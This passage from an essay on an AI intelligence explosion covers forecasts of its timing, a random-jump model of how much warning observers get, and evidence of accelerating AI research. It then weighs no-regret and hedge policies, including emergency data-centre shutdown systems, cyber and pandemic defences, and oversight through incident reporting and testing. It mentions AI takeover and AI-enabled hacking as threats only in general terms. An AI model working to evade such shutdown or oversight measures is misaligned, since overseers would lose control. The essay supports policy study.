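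Other close observers drew weaker conclusions from the METR report. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan that needs more time than that is bad, and so is one that fails if nothing happens in 2027. In lectures presented in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two. He has also spoken of a possible disaster within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that view an outlier even among people who fear takeover by AI, most of whom think such risks are more likely a few years away.

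### How much warning a random explosion would give

Ord expects the timing to remain uncertain until events are under way, when only hasty and blunt responses will be possible. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026), Li, Gao and colleagues calculate how much warning an observer could get in a model where progress depends partly on chance.

Capability rises in jumps in this model, rather than smoothly as in the deterministic growth model. Each new idea multiplies capability, A, by 1 + h, where h is the size of the idea. Ideas are independent of one another and always raise capability. The wait for the next idea is random, with an average proportional to 1/A^ε, where ε = λ − β. If ε is positive, the waits tend to shorten as capability rises. An explosion occurs only if ε is positive. Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a Cambridge working paper, so ε is 0.39. Their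 λ implies that doubling research effort more than doubles its output, whereas Jones's theory caps λ at 1.

They set the initial growth rate at one doubling every 4.5 months, or 0.154 a month. In their baseline case, the ideas are infinitely small, so luck averages out and capability becomes infinite after 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months. With larger ideas, the explosion is still certain, but its date is much less predictable. If each idea adds 1% to capability, the explosion comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each idea doubles capability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

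Li and colleagues then imagine an observer who must decide whether progress is accelerating or growing at a steady percentage rate. The observer sees every idea as it arrives and knows the initial rate and exactly how much each idea would speed up the next one if there is an explosion. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer decides once, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. The table gives the number of ideas needed and the time left at that point before capability becomes infinite.

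| Effect of each idea | Ideas needed | Average time to decision | Capability by then | Time left (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6 times the start | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| adds 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17 times | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| doubles capability | 9 | 17.3 months | 512 times | 0.85 to 2.8 months |
| multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000 times | 0.08 to 0.64 months |

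The observer needs several waiting times between ideas to see a trend. Small ideas arrive so often that the trend is visible before capability has risen fourfold. But if each idea doubles capability, capability is already 512 times higher when the ninth arrives, and most of the explosion is over.

Li and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody knows the size of a typical idea in AI research, or even what should count as one. A real observer would also be worse placed in most respects, because they would see papers, product releases and test scores instead of ideas, and would not know how strong an acceleration to look for. If the acceleration might be arbitrarily weak, no test on a fixed number of ideas can detect it reliably. Access to a company's internal records might make up for some of these disadvantages. The table shows the time left until capability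 becomes infinite, but AI could become dangerous well before then.

In the model, the remaining time is on average a fixed multiple of the current doubling time, so it makes sense to tie a plan to the doubling time instead of the calendar. If each idea doubles capability, there is a 95% chance that at least 2.15 current doubling times remain. Suppose that a safeguard takes 12 months to put in place. To have a 95% chance of finishing in time, a government would have to start while a doubling still takes at least 12/2.15, or 5.6 months. The model begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a government that starts on the first day has less than a 95% chance of finishing in time.

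Li and colleagues also give a reason for the long right-hand tails on forecasters' curves. The feedback may be only just strong enough for an explosion, in which case the wait could be enormous. Using one illustrative distribution of feedback strengths, they put the chance of an explosion at 74%. If one happens, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

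As in Ord's analysis, a fixed delay between finding an idea and using it removes the singularity. Growth would still be hard for an observer to keep up with, because with a delay of three months, the number of digits in A would double about every six months.

### The signs people are watching

The AI Futures Project first built its model on METR's time horizon. A longer horizon is good evidence that AI systems can complete longer tasks without help, but what that implies for AI research is less clear. The project doesn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Small disagreements about the shape of the trend also lead to very different forecast dates.

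The measure has also reached its upper limit. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it had already estimated one model's horizon at 16 hours or more. If the horizon now seemed to stop rising, observers could not tell whether progress had slowed or the test had too few hard tasks to measure it.

Anthropic publishes an index of how far it has automated its own research. In September 2026 it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the trend across the levels of automation, which gives a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. However, the index measures shares of work, which are a poor guide to speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before,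 the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with work that people lead, and METR's interviews suggest that this help accounts for most of the present speed-up.

The most direct sign is the pace of progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company tests by looking for a sustained twofold speed-up. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish writes that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promises a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

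Estimates of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models depend on the method. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the gain, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave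 them with little thought and a speed-up in one person's work is not the same as a speed-up for the whole company.

Even an undisputed doubling of the pace of progress would not establish that an explosion had begun, because progress that stays at twice its old rate is ordinary exponential growth with a shorter doubling time. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still more than double the pace. A second doubling within a year of the first would be much stronger evidence of an explosion. METR's researchers saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that they changed their minds about the obstacles several times and have little confidence in that conclusion.

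Outsiders could hardly have detected the acceleration. Zvi points out that, from released models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. The case for a lasting acceleration rests partly on models that Anthropic has not released, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That may well be right, but the redactions mean that other researchers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

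METR could look only because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic has since said that it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, but only as company policy. The report covers no other company. If the pace doubled at a developer without such an arrangement, outsiders would have to infer it from released models months later.

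## When a policy is worth adopting whether or not a singularity comes

Nobody can predict when a singularity would happen, and outsiders might not notice one starting, so it would help to know which policies are worth adopting whether or not one comes. People often call these "no-regret" policies. The term comes from climate policy, where American officials first used it to argue for acting early and later to argue for doing less.

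### The climate origin of the term

In January 1989 James Baker, the new American secretary of state, spoke to the recently formed Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists still disagreed about when and where the planet would warm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, Baker told the delegates that they should probably not wait for every uncertainty to be resolved, and that the first steps should make sense on their own merits. Energy efficiency was a common example of such a step, since it would reduce dependence on foreign oil as well as emissions. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, warned that efficiency would not be enough, because fossil fuels supplied 80% to 85% of the world's energy and their use was still growing.

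Baker had offered such measures as a place to start, but others soon treated them as the limit of what policy should do. The climate scientist James Hansen (2024) recalls in a draft memoir that his draft testimony described measures that would slow the growth of carbon dioxide and also make economic and environmental sense apart from any worry about the greenhouse effect. The White House budget office rewrote the passage to say that any measure to slow that growth *should* make sense on those terms. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (Hecht and Tirpak, 1995) reports that "no regrets" became one of three main principles of American policy in the negotiations that led to the 1992 climate convention. The others were to cover all greenhouse gases and to keep any targets non-binding. A text from the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs (2016) goes furthest, citing Roger Bate for the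 view that the only justified political actions are those that would be economically sound in themselves.

No-regret policies are a useful place for governments to start while they learn more. But if governments adopt only those policies, they give no weight to the benefit of preventing climate change, however likely or harmful that change may be. A government that applied the same limit to AI would be acting as though the probability of a singularity were zero.

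The IPCC's *No Regrets Options* defines a no-regret option as one that reduces emissions at a negative net cost, because its benefits, which by convention exclude avoided climate damage, are larger than the cost of carrying it out. A policy can be cheap or sensible without meeting this definition. The costs and benefits should include effects on third parties, such as local air pollution. In practice, most studies left out some of these external costs and some implementation costs, so they made the options look better than they were.

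If a policy would pay for itself but nobody has adopted it, the IPCC argues, markets or institutions must be working badly, for instance because buyers lack information or prices are distorted. A later report, IPCC (2007), adds two more sources of no-regret options. A climate measure may have side benefits such as cleaner air, and a carbon tax may raise money that lets the government cut a more harmful tax. Economists who assume that the economy is already efficient always find that cutting emissions has a cost, while those who start from the equipment people use often find savings. So anyone who claims to have found a no-regret policy should be able to name the failure it corrects.

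### The test

Suppose a policy costs c and brings a benefit of b if no singularity occurs and B if one does, all in the same units. The policy is no-regret if b and B are both greater than c.

If b is less than c but B is greater, the policy is a hedge. It loses something if no singularity occurs, and people adopt it because it may pay off enough if one does. Let p be the probability of a singularity. The expected benefit is then (1 − p) × b + p × B, and this is greater than c when

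p > (c − b)/(B − b)

A government could repair security flaws in hospital and power station software, which would stop ordinary criminals now and would matter more if AI systems became expert hackers. Or it could build an emergency shutdown system for large data centres, which would have a few uses in ordinary times but could be extremely valuable in an intelligence explosion.

| Policy | c | b | B | Net result without a singularity | Net result with one |
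|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 10 | 12 | 40 | +2 | +30 |
| Shutdown system | 10 | 4 | 100 | −6 | +90 |

The repairs are no-regret, so the government can go ahead without estimating p, the chance of a singularity. The shutdown system is a hedge, worth adopting only if p is above (10 − 4)/(100 − 4), or 6.25%. Someone who puts p at 10% should favour it, and someone who puts it at 2% should oppose it.

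The probability p should cover only the cases in which the policy would help. If the shutdown system would be useful only in a takeoff of days or weeks, p is the chance of a takeoff that fast, which is lower than the chance of a singularity of any kind. It also excludes events that come before the policy has had time to work. The formula assumes that the policy does not itself change p, which would be a poor assumption for a policy that speeds up AI research.

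Some policies are worth adopting if no singularity comes but not if one does. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, notes that some people expect brain-computer interfaces and other ways of augmenting intelligence to help against threats from superintelligent AI. He thinks they may help against a rogue system, but may also create new opportunities for misuse and so have the opposite effect. A medical benefit today would not make developing such a technology a no-regret policy if B turned out to be less than c, or even negative.

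### What is left for the hypothesis to do

The case for a strictly no-regret policy does not depend on the singularity hypothesis, so citing the singularity gives people an extra reason to do something they should do anyway.

The hypothesis can still change what people do. It can justify a hedge, as with the shutdown system, or doing more of something that already passes the test. Suppose the government has repaired the most important software and could spend another 10 on less important systems, where the benefit is 6 without a singularity and 30 with one. The first repairs were no-regret, but the extra spending is a hedge, worthwhile only if the probability of a singularity is above 4/24, or about 17%.

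Finally, the hypothesis can change which no-regret policy should come first. Suppose a vaccine project also costs 10. Its benefit is 70 without a singularity but only 12 with one, because AI systems would soon have developed the vaccine anyway. Both the vaccine and the repairs are no-regret, but if the government can afford only one, the vaccine does more good unless p is above 67%.

This is the problem of opportunity cost, which is what people give up when they spend money or effort on one thing rather than another. The simple form of the test ignores it. The shutdown system has a threshold of 6.25% only if the money would otherwise have done no better than break even. If the money would have gone to the repairs, the shutdown system is the better choice only when p is above about 12%. If it would have gone to the vaccine, the threshold is 43%. Skilled people are scarce too, since a country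 may have only a few hundred who can do this kind of security work.

On this view, expanding a good policy or prioritizing it over another good policy is also a hedge, because the government accepts a worse result if no singularity comes in order to get a better one if it does. Only a policy that beats every alternative in both cases would avoid this trade-off, and such policies are probably rare.

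People have to think about a singularity to find out whether B exceeds c, as Nielsen's example shows. This is the most obvious objection to the claim that no-regret policies don't need the hypothesis. But people only have to ask what the policy would do if a singularity happened, which doesn't require believing that one is likely.

A better objection is that nobody knows b exactly. If the repairs are worth 8 without a singularity instead of 12, they lose money in ordinary times. They are then a hedge with a threshold of 2/32, again 6.25%, so even a modest belief in the hypothesis is enough to justify them despite the error in b. The hypothesis therefore strengthens the case for policies that are only just no-regret. It adds little to the case for the vaccine, whose ordinary benefit is seven times its cost.

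The hypothesis may also draw attention to good policies that people have neglected. If hospitals have put off repairing their software for twenty years, a warning about AI hackers may prompt them to do it, but it doesn't change whether the repairs were worth making. If the government justifies the repairs as preparation for a singularity and none comes, voters may conclude that the money was wasted.

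### Rubin's "Beneficial Precaution"

Edward Rubin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, applies the climate lesson to the singularity in *Beneficial Precaution* (2020). He starts from the position of a policymaker who can't follow the technical arguments. Some experts think machines will soon design, build and operate other machines, while others call this science fiction. If it happens and nobody has prepared, he expects inequality to soar, a large part of the workforce to become unemployable, and democracy to collapse as a result.

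Technical specialists disagreed about climate change for about three decades. Rubin argues that governments should have used that time to adopt measures that had other benefits, such as renewable energy, mass transit and intelligent buildings. For the singularity, he proposes retraining unemployed people for service work, more money for the arts and other fulfilling pursuits, and education that prepares people for leisure as well as a job.

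Rubin's approach differs from the precautionary principle, which in most versions applies only once there is enough scientific evidence of a serious danger. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, doubts that the evidence about AI reaches that level. Rubin's approach doesn't require experts to agree, because much of its argument is based on immediate benefits.

However, his standard is looser than the no-regret test. He accepts policies that bring immediate benefits "or only minor detriments", and a policy with a minor detriment is a hedge. A hedge can be a poor one even if the possible loss is small. Suppose a policy costs 10 and brings 9 without a singularity and 12 with one. It can lose only 1, but its threshold is 33%. The shutdown system can lose 6, but its threshold is 6.25% because it achieves much more when it is needed. Since Rubin hopes only to soften the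 crisis, B may be modest for some of his proposals.

Job retraining is the easiest of them to check. To find b, evaluators have to compare people who were offered training with similar people who were not, because some trainees would have found work anyway. They also have to count the wages that trainees lose while they study, and the losses of people who would otherwise have got the jobs that trainees now fill. In randomised trials in the United States, broad programmes have often raised earnings little or not at all, while some programmes that train people for particular industries with unfilled jobs have raised them substantially. So retraining in general isn't a no-regret policy, though a well-designed programme might be.

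Even a good programme could fail the other half of the test. Suppose training costs $10,000 and raises a worker's pay by $1,500 a year. It takes almost seven years to pay for itself, ignoring interest. If AI takes over the job after three years, the training has brought in only $4,500. Rubin's choice of service work makes sense if people still want to be served by other people, but in the future he fears, many workers are unemployable whatever they have learned. Retraining would help most in a slow transition, where some occupations shrink while others grow. Education for leisure could be valuable in a world without jobs, but its benefit today is hard to measure.

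### Choosing without a probability

A policymaker who has no idea what p is can't use the threshold formula. One rule that doesn't require p is minimax regret, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, define the regret of a decision in a given scenario as its cost minus that of the best decision for that scenario. The policymaker finds the largest regret that each option could cause and picks the option for which this is smallest.

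If no singularity comes, the repairs are better than the shutdown system by 8, so someone who chose the shutdown system has a regret of 8. If one does come, the shutdown system is better by 60, so someone who chose the repairs has a regret of 60. Since 8 is less than 60, the rule favours the shutdown system, without an estimate of p.

Anderson and Zachary think the rule is attractive because it gives officials a clear procedure that protects them from accusations of favouritism. They also consider it sensibly cautious, because regret gives weight to the scenarios in which the choice makes a difference. A planner who minimised the worst possible cost might instead base the whole decision on one disaster in which every option does badly, even if the choice hardly matters there.

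The great weakness is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Add the vaccine to the list:

| Policy | Regret without a singularity | Regret with one | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| Shutdown system | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Vaccine | 0 | 88 | 88 |

Adding the vaccine moved the choice from the shutdown system to the repairs, even though the vaccine itself came last. An official who wanted the repairs could therefore get them by adding the vaccine to the list, and Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public contracts could exploit the rule in the same way. The result is also odd because, at any value of p, either the vaccine or the shutdown system has a higher expected benefit than the repairs.

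Herman Chernoff made the basic criticism of minimax regret in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) defends the rule, citing Amartya Sen's view that breaking an axiom is not enough to condemn a method of choice. It also points out that if the rule selects a single option, no other option on the list does at least as well in every scenario and better in some. That is true of the repairs here, but a mixture that isn't on the list can still beat them in both scenarios. If the government could split the money equally between the shutdown system and the vaccine, and the benefits were in proportion to the spending, it would get a net 27 without a singularity and 46 with one, compared with 2 and 30 from the repairs. When such splits are on the list, the rule gives 57% of the money to the shutdown system and the rest to the vaccine, which seems much more reasonable. So planners who use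 minimax regret should at least put mixtures on the list.

The choice of scenarios matters as much as the choice of options. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner has n quantities to set, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner considered. If a government only has to decide how much to spend on preparation, its answer could therefore depend on just two scenarios, perhaps no takeoff at all and the most extreme takeoff on the list. The government avoids guessing a probability, but its decision about whether to list an extreme scenario is just as arbitrary.

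Economists have still used the rule for climate policy. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied it to disagreements about climate models and about how much weight to give future generations. Their analysis points to a discount rate of 2% a year, a relatively low rate that gives the distant future more weight. They had rival models and a range of discount rates to work with, but nobody has anything as solid for life after a singularity.

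Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, have since tried to reduce the problem of which scenarios to include. They object that the usual theory treats every scenario as either fully possible or impossible, and instead give each one a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1 and weight the results by it. Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to 1, so a planner can raise one without lowering the others. Dominitz and Manski also allow for a leftover scenario that nobody has described, and suggest setting bounds on how good or bad it could be.

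Suppose that ordinary progress has a weight of 1 and a singularity has a weight of w. The weighted regret is then 60 × w for the repairs and 8 for the shutdown system, so the shutdown system has the lower regret if w is above about 0.13. The same choice follows if the probability of a singularity is above about 12%, since 0.13 to 1 is about the same ratio as 12% to 88%. With only two options and two scenarios, the weight is equivalent to a probability, and a policymaker who can't estimate one will struggle to estimate the other. The method may be more useful when there are many scenarios and some are only vaguely described.

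Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a different approach, robust decision making, in which analysts simulate how each policy performs across a wide range of futures. A BSPS talk abstract, *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, uses the example of flood walls. The analysts look for the conditions in which a design fails, use what they learn to invent new designs and more revealing futures, and repeat until they understand the trade-offs. People who use these tools often recommend "robust satisficing". *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes this as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

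The search for better options is the most valuable part, because it might find the split between the shutdown system and the vaccine, which minimax regret misses when nobody lists it. The final choice is harder to defend. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether the idea is plausible only because it relies on unstated probabilities. If 900 of 1,000 simulated futures contain no singularity, a policy that does well in "most futures" is one that does well without a singularity, and the analyst who chose the futures has in effect set p at 10%. They also ask why anyone should settle for good enough. In the worked example, the shutdown system is good enough if the maximum acceptable loss is 10 but not if it is 5, and the method gives a government no basis for choosing the limit.

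### The value of waiting

All these methods assume that people decide only once. But people can often wait and learn more, and economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose p is 10%. If the government builds the shutdown system now, it has a 90% chance of losing 6 and a 10% chance of gaining 90, for an expected gain of 3.6. If it could wait until it knew whether a singularity was coming and still build the system in time, it would build only if the system was needed, and the expected gain would be 10% of 90, or 9. So adopting a hedge today can be a mistake even if the hedge passes the threshold test.

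Waiting is better only if a shutdown system built at the last minute still brings a benefit of at least 46, rather than the full 100. Whether that is realistic depends on how much warning the government gets. In the random model of Li and colleagues, if each breakthrough is large, an observer who sees every one may still recognise an explosion only a month or two before it finishes. That is too little time for any government to design and install a shutdown system.

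A government may be able to pay for part of a policy now. If it spends 2 on designs, legal powers and trained staff, and can then build a fully effective system at short notice, the expected gain is 9 − 2 = 7, almost twice the gain from building everything today. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* gives this approach some support. It examines which "no regret" investments would benefit society whether or not a new risk from AI appears, and commonly finds that the tools for a crisis have to exist long before it arrives. Some writers call a broad strategy of this kind "radical optionality".

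*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends "doing less" about new technology and letting the law develop through court decisions. It argues that technological forecasts are unreliable and that early legislation has hidden costs, such as biased enforcement and rules that end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. Those costs belong in c, and advocates of early rules often leave them out. But courts normally act after someone has suffered harm. That works for defective products and false advertising, where later victims benefit from the first case, but it works poorly for an event that may happen only once.

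Acting early can also close off options. The IPCC mentions a broader sense of "no regret", in which a policy must not rule out something better later, but says the research had not taken it up. A shutdown system that works with only one kind of chip might lock the government into an old design, and a poorly drafted law might protect the companies that helped to write it. The broader sense suits AI better than the strict one because the technology changes so quickly, but it is harder to meet.

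### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Awkwardly, the threshold in this formula approaches zero as B grows. If a policy costs 10 and has no ordinary benefit, but someone claims that it would be worth 10 billion in a singularity, the threshold is one in a billion. Nobody can show that the probability is lower than that. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If the promised reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives you a reason to hand over the wallet.

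In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard writes that he has long distrusted this sort of calculation because people can use it to "justify" almost any policy. An essay published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, argues that the size of a catastrophe makes people forget how unlikely it is.

B measures the difference that the policy makes, not everything that is at stake. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost a trillion and that, if a singularity came, a project would reduce its probability by one in a billion. Then B is 1,000 and the threshold is 1%, which is no longer absurdly small. The problem remains, though, because somebody still has to estimate the reduction, and an estimate of one in a million would lower the threshold to 0.001%. With so little evidence, it is just as easy to believe that the project would raise the risk by a similar amount, in which case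 the expected benefit disappears. Test results would give much better grounds for believing that a project's B is positive.

Considering opportunity cost also helps. If a trillion is at stake, it is at stake for every project that might prevent the catastrophe, so the size of the stakes is no reason to prefer a bad project to a good one. Someone who takes the stakes seriously should look for the project that reduces the risk most for the money. But comparing these projects with one another doesn't prevent the size of the stakes from drawing all spending away from ordinary problems.

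Another response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. Someone who does this keeps the wallet, but the cutoff is arbitrary and the result depends on how people describe a risk. A danger with a probability of one in a thousand could arise in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of one in ten million. Someone who considered each way separately would ignore them all, so the cutoff has to apply to the danger as a whole.

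The objection is strongest against policies that nobody would support at an ordinary probability, and weaker against hedges like the shutdown system. Ord puts the chance of AI that could take over the world within five years at about one in five, which is far above one in a billion, though others give much lower figures. At p = 20%, the shutdown system is worth adopting as long as B is above 34, so it would still be worthwhile if the estimate of 100 were almost three times too high. Anyone who proposes a hedge can calculate in the same way how far B could fall before the policy stopped being worthwhile.

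## AI safety research and government preparation

Researchers and officials have listed many things governments could do about AI before anyone knows how fast it will progress. They often call these measures "no-regret" or "low-regret", but their definitions are looser than the no-regret test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of about 80 people in the US Capitol, counts as "no-regrets" any step that improves preparedness, awareness or institutional capacity without relying on confident predictions. That definition doesn't mention cost. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues ask that a measure either cost little or bring clear benefits even if the automation of AI research never becomes dangerous. A cheap measure with no ordinary benefit would meet that condition,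 but it is a hedge rather than a no-regret measure.

So the labels are of little help in choosing among the measures, which differ a good deal in their costs and in their benefits with and without a singularity.

### Defences against pandemics and cyberattack

An early-warning system for new diseases is the easiest measure to justify. Fist and colleagues want the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on one. Its staff would sequence the genetic material in samples from travellers, sewage and clinics to spot pathogens nobody was looking for. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting lost lives and health as well as lost output. If a pandemic that bad comes once a century, the expected loss is $160 billion a year, without counting any added risk from AI. The system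 would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by one part in 2,000.

AI could help people build biological weapons, which would make preparation more valuable. Fist and colleagues concede that the measured help to novices was not significant as of mid-2025, although models have kept improving on every biology benchmark since. They expect AI to help attackers more than defenders, because it can supply the information and practical know-how that attackers mostly lack. Defenders mostly need factories, stockpiles and equipment, which take time to build however much anyone knows. Luuk describes this kind of physical delay, which here puts defenders at a disadvantage. The delay is a reason to stock respirators and test air-cleaning equipment early, and both would also be useful against an ordinary flu pandemic. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and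 colleagues (2026) also recommend better disease surveillance and early warning, after a series of RAND exercises that rehearsed a crisis with advanced AI.

Rules that make DNA manufacturers screen their customers and orders are less clearly a no-regret policy. They add some expense and delay for manufacturers and honest researchers, and they achieve nothing unless somebody tries to order a dangerous sequence.

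Software repairs are an example of a no-regret policy, and detailed plans for them now exist. Fist and colleagues describe "Operation Patchlight", a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source code and give free AI tools and computing power to the people who defend critical infrastructure. Another plan, the "Great Refactor", would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents common memory errors. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their largest products to such errors, so preventing them could greatly improve protection against ordinary criminals.

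There is also limited time to carry out these plans. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI hacking ability doubles about every five months, and that Chinese and open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are about eight months behind the best American ones. Defenders therefore have perhaps eight months from when a leading company builds a new hacking ability until it is widely available. Finding flaws quickly doesn't help a hospital that takes a year to install the fixes, and a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Helping organizations install fixes may therefore be a better use of money than finding more flaws.

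In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this sort of work into a general programme, which he calls "defensive acceleration" or d/acc. It aims to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. Many of its projects would pass the no-regret test for the reasons already given, but it can be hard to tell which technologies favour defence. The same AI system can find a flaw for a repair team or for a thief, so its effect depends on who gets it first and how fast they can act. Defences that work well against criminals with AI tools also might not work at all against a system far more intelligent than its opponents.

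### Radical optionality

All these defences protect against dangers that people have already identified. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to be ready for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

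1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to deal with them.
3. A technology with effects that large, and with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments take years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

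Winter and Bullock don't defend the first assumption. In a later summary, Bullock (2026) weakens it to "some possibility" within about 15 years. Winter and Bullock defend the third by comparing AI with nuclear technology. Excessive regulation of nuclear power may have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution, because other fuels were burned instead, but hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. The fourth assumption matters most to the argument, because it is the reason a government can't wait and see.

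Winter and Bullock's first group of policies would give governments more information. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies would also have had to do the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details but did not oppose the idea. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

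Bills now before Congress would go further. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models used only by their own staff. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover an internal model that showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. Such reports would help officials notice failures that recur across companies in ordinary times, and they might be the first sign of trouble to reach anyone outside in an intelligence explosion. Because reporting takes so few resources, it is among the best measures on any of the lists.

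But a company has to notice an incident and admit to it, so Winter and Bullock also want to protect whistleblowers. Most American whistleblower laws protect only employees who report lawbreaking, which isn't enough when few laws cover AI. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock point out that a company could probably have legally released a model like that to the public without warning.

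Independent evaluation costs more. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the government. Fist and colleagues want it to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. Its British equivalent already receives about ten times as much funding as CAISI does. Agencies can use CAISI's tests in ordinary times to check whether a model is reliable enough to use, and in an intelligence explosion the government could use them to judge for itself whether a model had become dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing for abilities that matter to security, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, instead of relying on academic benchmarks. Evaluators will have to keep making harder tests, as METR found when models became too capable for its measure of time horizons.

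Winter and Bullock also want better protection for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a RAND report found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights without government help. Winter and Bullock suggest voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts. Companies already have a commercial reason to prevent theft. If rivals would catch up in eight months anyway, stronger security protects only an eight-month lead, but during a fast takeoff that lead could decide who controls the most powerful systems. Protection against ordinary thieves is therefore worth its cost even without a fast takeoff, while protection against foreign intelligence services is mostly a hedge against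 one.

They want governments to hedge by employing more technical experts than today's rules require, so that there is a reserve if something goes wrong. This would be expensive because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. They also suggest a much cheaper option, a "reserve corps" of experts who keep their private jobs and help the government in an emergency.

Finally, they want rules that officials can update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after a final training run for its base model that apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have had to pass a new law to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have done so much sooner. For similar reasons, Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal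 to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have removed the states' options without replacing them with federal rules. The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

### How much to spend

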